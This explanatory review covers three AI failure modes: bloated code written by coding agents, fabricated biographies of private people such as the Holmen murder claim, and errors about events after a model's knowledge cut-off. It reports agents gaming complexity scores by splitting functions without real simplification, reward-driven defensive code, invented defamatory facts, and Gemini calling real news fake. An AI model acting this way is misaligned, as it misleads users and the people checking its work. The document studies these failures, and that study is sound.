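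So agents did improve the repository they had struggled with a few months earlier, but on a different kind of task. Each change received an automatic score within minutes, based on the trained model's performance, not the code's simplicity. Many of the changes only adjusted numerical settings. The version that Karpathy published also runs on a single processor, and the *autoresearch* README excludes distributed training, so it lacks the multi-processor code that the agents had misread. These results don't show whether an agent would now leave his routine unchanged.

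Nanochat had been public since October, so newer models may have trained on it, but that would not explain why agents also became better at the rest of his work. It seems more important that agents stopped getting lost in his code but still wrote too much code. If unfamiliarity had caused both problems, they would probably have faded together, although this is one programmer's impression and not an experiment.

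### A common pattern or a trained habit

The first of two main explanations for the over-complex code is that models favor the most common pattern in their training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 out of 100 multi-processor programs in that data use DDP and the other uses a custom routine. An agent opens some of Karpathy's files, and what it reads is 50 times as likely in a program with a custom routine as in one with DDP. The odds of a custom routine are then 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%, so an agent that weighed this evidence perfectly would still think DDP more likely. But reading the routine itself should settle the question, so an agent that has read it and still asks for DDP is giving that code too little weight.

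The second explanation is that models pick up the habit in post-training. Karpathy (2025) suggested this himself on X a few days before he released nanochat. He called language models "mortally terrified of exceptions" and blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An exception is the signal a program raises when something goes wrong. Python raises one when a program divides by zero, so the line `return a / b` usually needs no extra protection. An over-cautious version catches the exception and returns 0, and the rest of the program continues with a false number. One user replied that models insert fake values so that a function can never fail.

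Training rewards could produce this. In an April 2026 post that Willison also quotes, Karpathy gave passing unit tests as an example of the explicit rewards behind the rapid progress in coding. If the reward depends only on passing such tests, a crash can lose all of it, while ten unneeded lines don't reduce it. Adding a safeguard to every program is then worthwhile even if it rescues only one in a thousand. Outsiders mostly cannot check whether developers also penalise surplus code.

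*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes two further ways that post-training can favour length. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that the improvement in score came largely from longer answers, and traced this to the reward model.

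The other route is a flaw in GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to the same problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average and weakens those below it. Let A be an answer's distance from the average and L its length in tokens. The original method divides by length, so each token receives a signal of

A / L

If two wrong answers both have A = −1, each token of a 100-token answer receives −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer receives −0.001. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Dividing by length also favours short correct answers over long ones. Liu and colleagues identified this problem and found that it artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones.

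Kadam points out that neither of these studies measured code quality, so it is plausible but unproven that their findings apply to bloated programs. The two main explanations also overlap. Public code for commercial products contains a great deal of error handling, so a model could have learned to add try-catch statements from pre-training, rewards or both.

The two explanations differ on ordinary tasks, where the user wants common code. Bloat should be mild there if it comes from a clash between an unusual design and a common one, but it should still appear if it is a trained habit.

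### Bloat in ordinary Python

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 36 programming problems in Python. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and must extend the program it wrote before. In one problem, it first builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. It must then add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic at the start has to rewrite much of it later.

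The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, and the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests. It also starts each checkpoint without its earlier conversation, so it knows its past decisions only from the code.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of bloat. One is verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. They used 137 rules to find wasteful constructions, such as a variable used only once, and a second check to find copied blocks. In a 200-line file with 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated lines, of which 10 are both, verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10) / 200 = 40%.

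Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple "if" or loop adds one. The measure then weights each function by its length:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

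For a program with three functions, the calculation goes like this:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Second | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Third | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only the first function exceeds 10, so erosion is 200 / 240, or about 83%.

Fifteen models were tested, each in an agent program such as the one its developer makes. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. No agent passed every test for an entire problem. The best one, which used GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints.

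In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It first used argparse, Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. The agent later replaced argparse with its own longer loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Here the agent moved away from the standard tool, the reverse of what happened in nanochat, so a pull towards the most common pattern can't be the cause.

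Almost all of the increase in verbosity came from duplicated code, which nearly doubled over the course of a problem. The density of other wasteful constructions rose by only 0.3%.

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to human code in 473 public Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human repositories, but typically much more slowly than in the agents' code.

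The comparison is imperfect because the human programmers were solving different problems, and many had reasons to keep their code tidy, whereas the agents were told only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. The rates of decay are also hard to compare because a checkpoint that adds a whole feature is a bigger step than many human commits.

Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that agents merely reproduce typical public code, because their programs should then look roughly like the repositories. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub, which might be expected to be messier, scored about the same as famous ones. The training data also contain tutorials, abandoned scripts and code written by other models, so the match need not be exact, but a factor of two is a large difference.

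Differences between models support the same conclusion. On the same problems, average erosion fell across OpenAI's releases, from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, and rose slightly across Anthropic's, from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two companies have probably trained on much the same public code, so the gap more likely comes from post-training or the surrounding agent software. Neither company has released the data that would settle the question.

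Bloat is therefore a poor sign of unfamiliarity. Suppose again that 10% of requests are unfamiliar, and that erosion rises in 77% of the rest, as it did in these ordinary Python tasks. Even if it rose in every unfamiliar case, seeing erosion rise would lift the probability of unfamiliarity only from 10% to about 13%. Karpathy's DDP story is better evidence for his guess than the bloat was, because repeatedly trying to restore a component that the code's author has removed is a much more specific symptom.

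The software that organises a model's work can also add complexity, even when the model and the task stay the same. In *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Ashrafi (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the 164 short Python tasks in the well-known HumanEval test. Each model attempted every task in six set-ups. In the simplest, it wrote the code in one go. Others added an analyst that planned the solution, a tester that criticised the code without running it, or a debugger that ran the code and asked for repairs. The same model played every role.

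The set-ups fell into two groups, and code from one group was 50–130% more complex than code from the other. Separating the analyst from the coder made programs more complex. Adding the debugger to that pair made them simpler again, and adding the tester as well made them more complex again. The set-ups that produced more complex code solved no more tasks, and the difference in complexity remained when Ashrafi counted only programs that passed. HumanEval is so widely known that models have probably seen many of its tasks in training, so unfamiliarity is an especially unlikely cause of the extra complexity.

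### What prompts and measurements change

If agents write bloated code out of habit, they should be able to write simpler code when someone asks for it. Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed the kinds of excess to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any code. The list worked better:

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 473 human repositories | 19% | 34% |
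| All agents, ordinary prompt | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, plan first | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5, list of excesses to avoid | 21% | 21% |

With the list, GPT-5.5's code was about as verbose as the human code and less eroded, so the model must already have been able to write such code. According to the paper's abstract, prompts help by up to a third, but in the detailed results erosion fell by more than that, 34–57%, for the three models given the list.

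The improvement had drawbacks. The share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed all the tests fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the cost per checkpoint rose by an average of 12% across models and prompts. Programs also started in better condition but then worsened at about the same rate as without the prompts, except when GPT-5.4 was given the list.

Kadam is more sceptical of prompts. He tested ten techniques on four models and found that a general request for quality barely changed complexity when the model had a single attempt, and increased the number of problems that automatic code checkers reported. A list of specific faults is probably easier to follow than a request for good code, and large programs leave more room for improvement than short exercises. Kadam got better results by having the model write several versions and using a code checker to help pick one. With equal numbers of model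 calls, this matched or beat prompting, planning and self-criticism in most comparisons. On two of the four models, however, generating more versions lowered the share of correct programs.

Giving agents measurements while they worked had a much larger effect on erosion. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, November 2026) tested this with four models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each time an agent changed code, a program measured the altered functions and sent the agent a list of those with a complexity above 6. A control group received reminders equally often, but without measurements.

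On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the control group ended with erosion between 5% and 70%, depending on the model. With the measurements, erosion stayed at about 2% or less at every checkpoint. For Haiku, the reminders alone lowered erosion by 38 points, and the measurements lowered it by another 4.5.

Much of the gain came from splitting functions, which can improve the score without making a program simpler. In the worked example above, the first function has 19 branches. An agent could divide them among three functions with complexities of 8, 7 and 7, which would cut erosion from 83% to zero without removing any branches. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged each function that a program used only once back into the function that called it. After this merging, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion on SlopCodeBench remained for the three models other than Haiku. Part of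 the simplification was real, however, because total branching also fell by 14–21% for those models and verbosity improved.

The feedback had no clear effect on correctness for any single model, but one combined analysis found a small drop in correctness on SlopCodeBench when agents received both the complexity list and a report on untested lines. When agents received only the report on untested lines, erosion rose on SlopCodeBench for three of the four models.

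The models learned nothing new about Python from the prompts or the measurements, so the excess in these ordinary tasks came largely from their default behavior. The first explanation for nanochat could still be right, since a clear instruction could also overcome a pull towards DDP. But it makes sense for a user who receives a bloated program to ask for a shorter one before drawing any conclusion about the training data.

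### Reasoning that goes on too long

Answers can also be more complex than the task needs. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Chen and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, use the term "overthinking" for long computation on simple problems that brings little benefit. Xue and colleagues examined such steps in programming tasks and found that models often succeeded just as well with modestly fewer of them, so some of the steps were unnecessary even on standard tasks. Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether long reasoning leads to long code.

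Some questions leave out a premise needed to answer them. Suppose Anna buys three bags of apples and the question is how many apples she has. The correct response is one sentence pointing out that the number of apples in a bag is missing. If a model instead writes pages, trying out bag sizes and rereading the question, the difficulty of the problem doesn't explain the length, because removing the number made the right answer easier to reach.

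The way models are rewarded in training probably explains this behaviour. Reinforcement learning on mathematics needs problems with answers that software can check, and a question about Anna's apples has no such answer. If one is included by mistake and the software checks for a number the model cannot work out, nearly every attempt scores zero. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average, so when all the attempts score zero, the model learns nothing from the problem, including when to stop. A developer could fix this by including unanswerable questions and rewarding the model for naming the missing information.

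The two explanations partly overlap here. If post-training tasks include almost no unanswerable questions, such questions are out of distribution for that stage, however often they appear on the web. In tests by Dasu and colleagues, models wrote code for packages that don't exist. This may have a similar cause, since most programming exercises can be solved.

To test whether reward training causes the habit, one could give the same model pairs of questions that differ only in whether a number is missing, both before and after that training. If the training is responsible, removing the number should lengthen the model's reasoning more after training than before.

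### Separating the two explanations

The same approach would work for code, with the model's familiarity with the code as a second factor. Researchers would need versions of an open model from before and after reward training, both already able to follow instructions, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the rewards. They would also need pairs of repositories that do the same job, one with a standard component such as DDP and the other with a custom routine of similar length and difficulty. Each version of the model would make the same small change to each repository, and the researchers would count the lines they could delete from the result without breaking it.

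With invented numbers, the average count of surplus lines might look like this:

| | Standard component | Custom routine |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10 | 30 |
| After reward training | 40 | 60 |

In this example, the unusual design adds 20 lines with either version of the model, and reward training adds 30 in either repository, so both explanations would be partly right. If the last figure were 100 instead of 60, reward training would be making the model especially cautious in unfamiliar code, and it would no longer make sense to say how many of the extra lines each cause added.

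Researchers could test the causes directly in two further ways. They could continue the pre-training on repositories that use the custom routine, much as Giagnorio and colleagues did with Gleam and MoonBit code. If the surplus shrank only for that design, unfamiliarity had caused it. They could also repeat the reward training with a small penalty for unnecessary lines and see whether the surplus shrank everywhere. The tests would have to include invalid inputs and failing connections, because otherwise error handling that the program needs would be counted as surplus.

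## Invented details about private people

A private person's name may appear only a few times in a language model's training data, or not at all. When asked about that person, the model can still write a biography, because it has learned from many others what biographies contain, such as a home town, a family, a job and some reason for public interest. Readers usually have no quick way to check these details.

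### The Holmen case

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian from Trondheim with three sons and no public role. He asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" According to the false answer, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and he had received 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder the third.

Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but ChatGPT's answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen says in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that the age gap between the boys was also roughly right.

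Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025, the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. noyb asked Datatilsynet to make OpenAI delete the false output and train the model further until it gives accurate results about Holmen, and also suggested a fine.

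This was noyb's second complaint about ChatGPT. The first, filed with the Austrian regulator in April 2024, was about a wrong birth date (Fortune, 2024). According to TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'*, ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, when it should have answered that it did not have the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it for certain prompts (noyb, *AI hallucinations*, 2025).

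### Disclosure, invention and luck

A model can be right about a person without having learned anything about them. It can also be wrong while faithfully repeating its training data. That gives four possibilities for any statement about a person:

| | Learned from material about this person | Not learned from such material |
|---|---|---|
| True | Disclosure of training data | Lucky guess |
| False | Repetition of someone's error | Invention |

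A language model can disclose a personal detail without copying a passage from its training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation, which is tied to a particular text, from knowledge, which a model can express in new words. A search for copied passages would therefore miss a person's home town if the model had learned it and stated it in a new sentence.

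A model can also turn true material about one person into a false statement about another. Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, had written about criminals for years, and Microsoft's Copilot presented him as the perpetrator of the crimes he had covered. His name did appear next to those crimes, but Copilot got his role wrong.

ChatGPT probably invented Holmen's supposed conviction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb found no link between his name and any murder case in newspaper archives. It is less clear where ChatGPT got the true details about him. They could have come from web pages or from somebody's earlier chats, since OpenAI trains its models on some of its users' conversations, according to a joint report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators.

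They could also have come from earlier in the same conversation. Holmen had already asked ChatGPT about his brother and other matters in that chat, and noyb published only a screenshot of the one answer. noyb says ChatGPT's memory function was off, but that function concerns previous chats, and the model still had access to earlier messages in the current one. The Decoder asked ChatGPT and four rival chatbots the question and could not reproduce the story. OpenAI had changed the product by then, so the failed attempts are weak evidence about the original answer.

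The correct details could be a coincidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that one Norwegian father in 25 comes from Trondheim and one in 30 has exactly three sons and no daughters. If the two are unrelated, a made-up biography of a Trondheim man with three sons fits one father in 750. A match is unlikely for any one man, but if ChatGPT had given the same biography to 75,000 fathers, those details would have been correct for about 100 of them. Those fathers would have been the most alarmed and the most likely to contact a privacy group.

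The remedy depends on whether the model disclosed a detail from its training data or invented it. A developer can stop a disclosure by removing the source from the training data, but an invented detail has no source. noyb warns that the false data in the murder story may still be part of the model's dataset. If the model invented the story, it probably never held a record of it, only a tendency to complete biographies, and the developer would have to block the answer or train the model to abstain. The story could still enter later training data, because OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations for training by default.

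The law has a similar difficulty in deciding whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. By that test, the true details in the answer about Holmen matter a great deal, whatever their source, because they identify him and make the rest look factual.

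### Web search and the regulators

ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb reported in March 2025 that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that search had since improved its accuracy.

This is good evidence that the product changed, but weak evidence that the underlying model did. With search, the model can read pages about a person instead of completing a biography from memory, but without search it might still invent one. The Holmen case can no longer show whether the model changed, because a search for his name now finds articles about the complaint. Search also doesn't help much when there are no pages about a person, unless the model declines to answer when it finds nothing. It can also return pages about someone else with the same name.

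In its complaint, noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, and it accused the company of seeking "protection by inaction" from the Irish regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had nevertheless become the lead authority by 30 June 2025. About 20 months after filing, in roughly November 2026, noyb's case register still listed the complaint as pending and recorded no ruling.

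Canadian regulators' findings concern OpenAI's early models, which the company has since retired. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* reports that until recently OpenAI had not assessed whether personal information in ChatGPT's answers was accurate. OpenAI now uses web search to handle correction requests, and it filters web pages and licensed data before training to mask details such as names and phone numbers. The federal office considers the complaint conditionally resolved, but British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved because their consent rules are stricter.

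### Facts that appear only once

It is easy to get a chatbot to mix true and false personal details, as in the answer about Holmen, on a smaller scale. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave the wrong title and year. The DeepSeek and Meta models also got the title and year wrong, and they placed him at Harvard and MIT, respectively.

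Their theory explains why such errors should be expected even from perfectly accurate training data. It compares two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that could do the first reliably could also do the second, by checking whether it gives a statement a high probability. Errors in judging therefore imply errors in producing:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

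Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. For the statements whose model probability exceeds a threshold, it is the absolute difference between their total probability under the model and their actual share of the training distribution.

When people's birthdays never appeared in training, no method can tell true dates from false ones better than chance, so the misclassification rate on an equal mix of the two is about one half. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so V/E is about 0.003. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.003 − δ, or 99.7% minus δ. Because δ is small for a well-calibrated model, such a model will nearly always be wrong if it always names a date for these people.

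The remaining problem is to estimate how often an unseen fact will come up, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and Vempala had used a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds someone sees belong to species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. The number of facts seen only once can be used in the same way to estimate how often an unseen fact will come up.

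The singleton rate applies this idea to training data. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 80 million are about two million better-known people. The singleton rate is the share of statements that are about the first group, which is 20 million / 100 million = 20%. That group's share of the people is much higher, at 20 million out of 22 million, or 91%.

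Kalai and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − s(N) − δ

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and s(N) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples, N, grows. With 364 wrong dates, 2/E lowers the bound only from 20% to about 19.5%. For yes-or-no questions, which have a single wrong answer, the bound is useless.

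The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data, and that δ is small. Birthdays are more arbitrary than home towns, because a Norwegian name makes a Norwegian town more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after pre-training. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches the training text so badly that δ becomes large. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, so the bound does not show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product.

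### Why guessing earns marks

Post-training could teach abstention, but right-or-wrong marking, which gives nothing for "I don't know", rewards guessing instead. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold, t, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, its expected score is

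p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess that is 60% likely to be right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. Under right-or-wrong marking the same guess is worth +0.6. The expected score is exactly zero when p equals the threshold:

| Chance that the answer is right | Right-or-wrong marking | Threshold of 0.75 |
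|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | +0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |

The proposal is to change the scoring of the main benchmarks that developers already compete on. Adding a few hallucination tests would do little, because on all the other benchmarks a model that always guesses would still beat an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

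The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from marking. The argument is based on theory and a review of how existing benchmarks award points, not on an experiment that trained the same model under both marking rules. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that is wrongly 90% confident in an invented criminal conviction would still report it.

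### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, suggests what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It traces the model's computations through its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

One group of features, labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks a question and leads the model to decline. "Known entity" features, which respond to familiar people and things, suppress this default. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the "known entity" features, the default switches off and the model answers "basketball". The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" does not activate them, so the default stays on and the model declines to answer.

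When Lindsey and colleagues then switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently answered that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features alone was enough to make the model invent an answer instead of declining to give one.

The same thing can happen without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model could not recall a suitable paper. Recognising a name and recalling a particular fact about the person are partly separate processes, so the first can succeed when the second fails.

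This account fits Schrems well, since he is widely known but his exact birthday is not. It fits Holmen less well, because he had no public profile and his name should have left the default on. Perhaps the earlier messages about his brother led the model to treat his name as familiar, or perhaps that version of ChatGPT had a weaker default or none. Anthropic studied its own model, not ChatGPT, and its tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

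### Things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a benchmark released in June 2026, measures how often models abstain when they should. It uses 62,411 names for things that do not exist: 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 entities such as festivals, elections and accidents. Jung and Gonen made the names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they joined "Methods in", a common opening for conference names, with "Intelligent Human" to invent a conference called Methods in Intelligent Human.

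To check that the names were new, the researchers searched Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded every name that occurred in it. They then asked models either whether the named thing existed or about one of its properties, such as its meaning, date or place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and the researchers counted every other reply as a hallucination.

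Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the full set and, on average, hallucinated in 16.2% of replies about whether something existed and 33.4% of replies about what it meant. The models can often recognise a false name when asked directly whether it exists, but they are more likely to accept it when the question assumes that it does. The question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" similarly assumes that there is something to tell about him.

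Hallucination rates differed more between models than between questions. Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of its replies and Mistral in 33.9%, compared with 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 and 7.3% for Llama 3.1. The models are similar in size, and none can have learned facts about things that do not exist, so missing knowledge cannot explain a tenfold difference. Training in when to abstain is a more likely reason. But the models that abstained most often on false names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their advantage came from a general tendency to abstain.

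Some of the answers counted as hallucinations are arguably reasonable. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible interpretation, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Such cases may account for part of the gap between questions about whether a term exists and questions about what it means.

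Jung and Gonen conclude that made-up names can stand in for rare real ones in tests. Extending this to private people is an inference, because their benchmark contains no people. When they drew on PopQA, an existing set of questions about subjects that range from popular to obscure, they removed the questions about people. A private person also exists, unlike an imaginary festival, so "he does not exist" would be false and the only right answer is "I don't know."

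### Artificial people

To learn when a model starts to invent details about people, researchers need to know exactly which people appear in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues therefore used artificial biographies of imaginary people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of residence. None of the attributes could be inferred from the others. A program generated each biography by choosing one sentence pattern per attribute and shuffling the sentences.

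They trained small models from scratch on these texts. The default model had eight layers and 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. To distinguish knowledge from memorised sentences, they tested each model on people it had seen in training, using sentence patterns it had not seen applied to those people.

The models learned in three phases. First they picked up general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Then their performance plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows nothing about any individual. Finally they began to connect names with the right attributes. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the models were developing the internal connections that later let them look up a person by name. Attention patterns determine what information passes between tokens. When Zucchet and colleagues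 gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

As soon as the models could recall details about people they had read about, they also began to hallucinate, becoming overconfident about people they had not read about. If there are 100 equally common birthplaces, the best prediction for an unknown name gives each place a probability of 1%. A model that has learned more about the world but is overconfident might give one place 90%, although it will be wrong 99 times out of 100. On the usual measure of prediction error, the even spread scores 4.6 and the overconfident prediction averages 6.8.

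The singleton theory describes errors by a calibrated model, which spreads its probability over many dates and then picks one. Its answer is likely to change each time, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. An overconfident model may instead repeat the same false date. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between repeated answers, so it can catch the calibrated model's errors more easily than the overconfident model's. Probes instead check for signs of uncertainty inside the model.

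Zucchet and colleagues also found that teaching models about new people through later training worked poorly, because it quickly damaged what the models knew about earlier ones. If that holds for large models, OpenAI could perhaps fine-tune its model to be accurate about Holmen, as noyb requested, but doing the same for everyone who complains could introduce errors about other people. The experiment used far smaller models and very regular texts, so the damage may be less severe in a commercial system.

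### An ordinary question with an unusual subject

It is doubtful that this failure counts as distribution shift either, because "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is as ordinary a question as the one about Adam Kalai's birthday. Holmen's full name may never have appeared in the training data, but almost every prompt would be out of distribution if containing an unseen string were enough. The singleton bound also predicts errors without any shift, since it assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data.

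A shift in whom users ask about can make a model wrong much more often. Published text is mostly about people who have done something notable, whereas users also ask about themselves, their neighbours and job applicants. Suppose a model always answers, and is right about familiar people 95% of the time but always wrong about unfamiliar ones. If 20% of questions are about unfamiliar people, it is wrong 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24% of the time. If that share rises to 60%, the same model is wrong 0.4 × 5% + 60% = 62% of the time.

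Replies such as "I don't know" may be rare in pre-training data, because people who have never heard of someone seldom publish a page to say so. On the web, a question about a person usually comes with an answer. A model has to learn from post-training that "I don't know" is often the best reply, and the differences between models on PhantomBench suggest that some developers have taught this far better than others.

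That lesson matters more because OpenAI masks personal details in training data. Masking should reduce disclosures, but it also increases the number of people a model has no information about. If Holmen's home town and sons came from a web page, masking might have kept them out of the answer, but it would not have prevented the murder story.

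## Questions about events after the knowledge cut-off

Training data can't cover events that happened after the developer finished collecting it. These gaps should be easier to anticipate than missing personal details, such as a private person's birthday that few people ever wrote down, because most developers state a knowledge cut-off. But a model's knowledge often becomes sparse well before that date, and the model may not detect that a question depends on later events.

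### Outdated, invented, denied or declined

A model that lacks the facts can present an outdated answer as current, invent an answer, deny that the event happened, or say that it doesn't know.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give an example of an outdated answer in *LLMLagBench*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need any intervention. The model applied higher, less protective thresholds from American workplace standards and gave no caveat that these might be out of date. According to the paper, 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cut-off. The example is imperfect because the question, as the paper describes it, names no country, so a model with newer data might also have applied American rules.

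*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes an invented answer from Gemini in Antigravity, Google's tool for coding agents. While a user was converting a website to another format, Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war. Every link it added led to a missing page, and it then gave as the reason that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several good, current links. The user wondered whether Google had trained the coding model differently, but the website may have just searched the web.

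The best-known case of a model denying the current date involved Andrej Karpathy on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and that its replies rejected the date he gave. He showed it news articles, images and search results. Its replies called these AI-generated fakes that he had uploaded and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. After he turned it on, the model retrieved the news, and its replies confirmed the date and included an apology.

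When Pęzik and colleagues asked Mistral Small 3.2 about events in 2025, it declined to answer nearly every question and got all 15 of its attempted answers wrong. They also tested PLLuM, which another team had made by training the same model further. PLLuM earned at least partial credit on 47 of 252 questions about events after its cut-off and scored zero on the other 81%. It must have attempted many more answers than the original, so the extra training had apparently made the model less likely to abstain.

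These responses can overlap. The boxer George Foreman died on 21 March 2025. If a user asks when he died and the model replies that he is still alive, it is both giving outdated information and denying the event. Outdated answers are probably the hardest for users to catch. A made-up link fails as soon as someone clicks on it, but an old safety limit was once correct, and a quick search may turn up pages that still quote it.

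### Why a model does not know today's date

A model's parameters stay fixed after training and don't record how much time has passed since. Unless the application puts the date in the input, the model has to guess it from the training data, where the latest events happened just before the cut-off.

Without a date in the input, a model should assume that the current date is several months after its latest training data, rather than the cut-off itself, because people only use a model after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a stated cut-off of June 2026, and promises not to retire it before 1 September 2027. The middle of that year is 1 March 2027, eight months after the end of June 2026.

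Telling a model the current date does not always correct its answers. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user told Gemini 2.5 that it was 29 March 2025, but the model kept answering that it was May 2024. It claimed to have confirmed this on a website that shows the time, and it called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case from November 2025 in which Gemini 3 edited a non-fiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt, the instructions that an application places before the conversation, gave the correct date. In its written reasoning, the model still treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future and expressed doubt that GPT-5 existed.

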